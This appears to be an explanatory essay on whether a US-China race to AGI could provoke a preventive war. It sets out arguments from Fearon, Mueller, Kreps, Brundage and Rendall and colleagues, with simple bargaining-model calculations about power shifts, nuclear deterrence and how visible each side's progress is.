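Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war before the nuclear age to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

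In the running example, if a monopoly on AGI raised the leader's chance of victory only from 0.5 to 0.65, the shift of 0.15 would be less than the total cost of war, 0.2, so the leader would not attack at any diffusion rate. The danger of escalation can also deter an attack, even if the shift is large. Suppose a nuclear exchange would cost each side twice the whole stake every year. A 5 per cent risk of one would raise each side's cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2. The total cost would then match a power shift of 0.4, and the leader would stay at peace. If leaders thought losing the AI race was as bad as a nuclear exchange, the exchange would cost only as much as the stake itself, and it would take a 10 per cent risk to deter them.

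Fearon allows for some exceptions. AGI could help a state seize territory that matters less to its rival, and better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A state that improved its chances of a successful first strike would probably provoke countermeasures, and the resulting arms race could be dangerous. Still, he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about mutual fear in a crisis.

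The OpenAI paper describes a scenario that tests this argument, in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, so that a decade brings a century of progress. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, and detection technology could be far ahead of them before the last one enters service. Fearon expects states to find ways around such advances. He mentions a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. His argument is strongest if states have time to adapt. A sudden advance could open a window for an attack before the countermeasures were ready.

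Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion because they assume, without arguing for it, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. If Fearon is right, this assumption is false and the rival has much less reason to attack.

If the assumption is true, fear of nuclear retaliation might not prevent an attack, according to Katzke and Futerman. A state that expects to lose its deterrent permanently might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, since both sides would want to avoid a nuclear war. They mention cyberattacks, conventional weapons and even tactical nuclear weapons, and suggest that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely because full retaliation would seem less likely. They call such an attack pre-emptive, but in the sense used here it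 would be preventive.

Mueller also thinks some attacks would be too small or ambiguous to risk a nuclear response, though neither side would know exactly where the limit is. Nuclear weapons may therefore do much more to prevent a war over AI than to prevent sabotage.

### Belief in a power shift

Mueller argues, in reply to arguments like Fearon's, that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. Even if a disarming strike is impossible, a state might attack because it fears that its rival will soon be capable of one. In the models, the relevant quantity is the size of the power shift that leaders expect, which they may greatly overestimate.

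The belief has to be fairly strong, however. Suppose a leader is unsure whether its own chance of victory would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 or stay the same if its rival acquired AGI. With the costs from the running example and λ = 0.2, the leader attacks only if it thinks the fall is at least 78 per cent likely. If λ is 0.5, meaning the leader expects its rival to catch up sooner, the threshold drops to 61 per cent.

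A state with a motive to attack will do so only if it also expects force to help. Mueller distinguishes three ways to persuade a rival that force won't help: protecting AI projects, threatening retaliation, and making peace more rewarding. All three have weaknesses against small attacks. Protection reduces the chance that an attack succeeds, but if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying, even a small chance may be enough. A threat of retaliation works poorly if the attacker expects to remain anonymous. A state losing the race might also accept retaliation against its own AI industry, since its rival would have more to lose.

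Rewards most clearly matter when a state is desperate. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which started a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. The models represent this desperation as a fall in the value of peace, which can lead to war even if the chance of victory is poor.

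### Speed and visibility

Kreps argues in the same collection that a quick race could be safer than a slow one. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when states know that it may be coming but cannot judge each other's progress or intentions. She compares this period to the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She hopes that once AGI exists, governments could use it to simulate crises and see how a rival might interpret their actions.

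A shorter ambiguous period leaves fewer chances for a misjudgement. If each year carried a 2 per cent risk of war by mistake, the risk would be about 33 per cent over 20 years and 10 per cent over five.

A quick race also brings the power shift sooner and leaves less time to compensate the loser. Under Powell's formula, a laggard whose chance of victory will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 can still accept a deal if the fall takes three years, but if it takes two, the laggard fights even when the leader offers everything it can. Kreps would therefore have the stronger case if uncertainty were the main danger and AGI changed the balance of power only gradually.

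Her argument also assumes that rivals can observe each other's test results, computing use and some information about new models. She concedes that transparency is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and that China might prefer secrecy. She welcomes open-weight models because they give everyone a shared technical baseline. In the models, a leader that published its weights would also be choosing to raise λ.

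The other problem is that visibility can help a laggard decide when to attack. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would probably be too large to hide, so a rival could see the threat approaching. They say a race might also not risk a major war if the rival failed to recognise how important superintelligence is, or thought it could still win. A leader can't rely on the first, and the second requires a race so close that the leader might lose.

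Stolen research secrets would help a laggard catch up, which could make it more willing to wait, but they would also reveal how close the leader was to success. A laggard that learned it was only months from defeat, and had stolen too little to catch up, would have a stronger motive to attack than before the theft.

Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed. In his essay for the same collection, he argues that competition pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security, and that an international crisis is probably the default outcome. He also expects other states to be close behind the United States even if it keeps its lead, because AI companies are far from able to stop sophisticated spies. He thinks those states' main constraint would be the computing power needed to adapt and run what they stole.

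Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is right, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and the main danger will be how little time states have to adjust.

### The view in autumn 2026

The most recent assessment is *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). It treats war as one of three dangers of racing, along with being overtaken by the rival and losing control of the AI. It notes that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage have started preventive wars in the past, but gives several reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also wrote *Against racing to AGI*.

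One reason a preventive attack may be unlikely is that superintelligence is still theoretical. Policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, so leaders expect a smaller shift in power. Another is that an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and the authors are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough. Finally, both leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it's hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

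Rendall and colleagues also explain how these doubts could fade. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves, and suggest that this process may already be in its early stages. Kreps expects visible progress to calm rivals, but progress of this kind could alarm them.

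Leaders' public statements may also change what their rivals believe. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a 2024 recommendation by a US congressional commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Neither is a threat to attack, but both signal to other countries that the United States expects to gain a great deal from winning. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

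The sceptical assessments overlap in their authors and sources. Mueller wrote a 2025 article with Burdette on why AI probably won't cause the next big war, and he also co-wrote RAND's reply to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and RAND's resilience strategy. Rendall and colleagues cite Burdette and Demelash for their doubts about a war between nuclear powers. The agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

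Pruet and colleagues report that nobody they interviewed felt confident predicting how AI would affect international security. They find no consensus in the national security community on what peace would require. Some of the technical questions they list as unresolved bear on whether AI could bring a decisive advantage, whether it would encourage pre-emption, and how quickly its capabilities would spread.

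The models treat each state as a single decision-maker, which fits China fairly well. But the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) points out that private companies make many of the key decisions about AI in the United States, so a rival might attack a project that the American government neither directed nor fully understood. IAPS expects that Washington would take a larger role if China began to sabotage American projects.

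AI could also contribute to a war started for reasons other than stopping an AI programme. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions.
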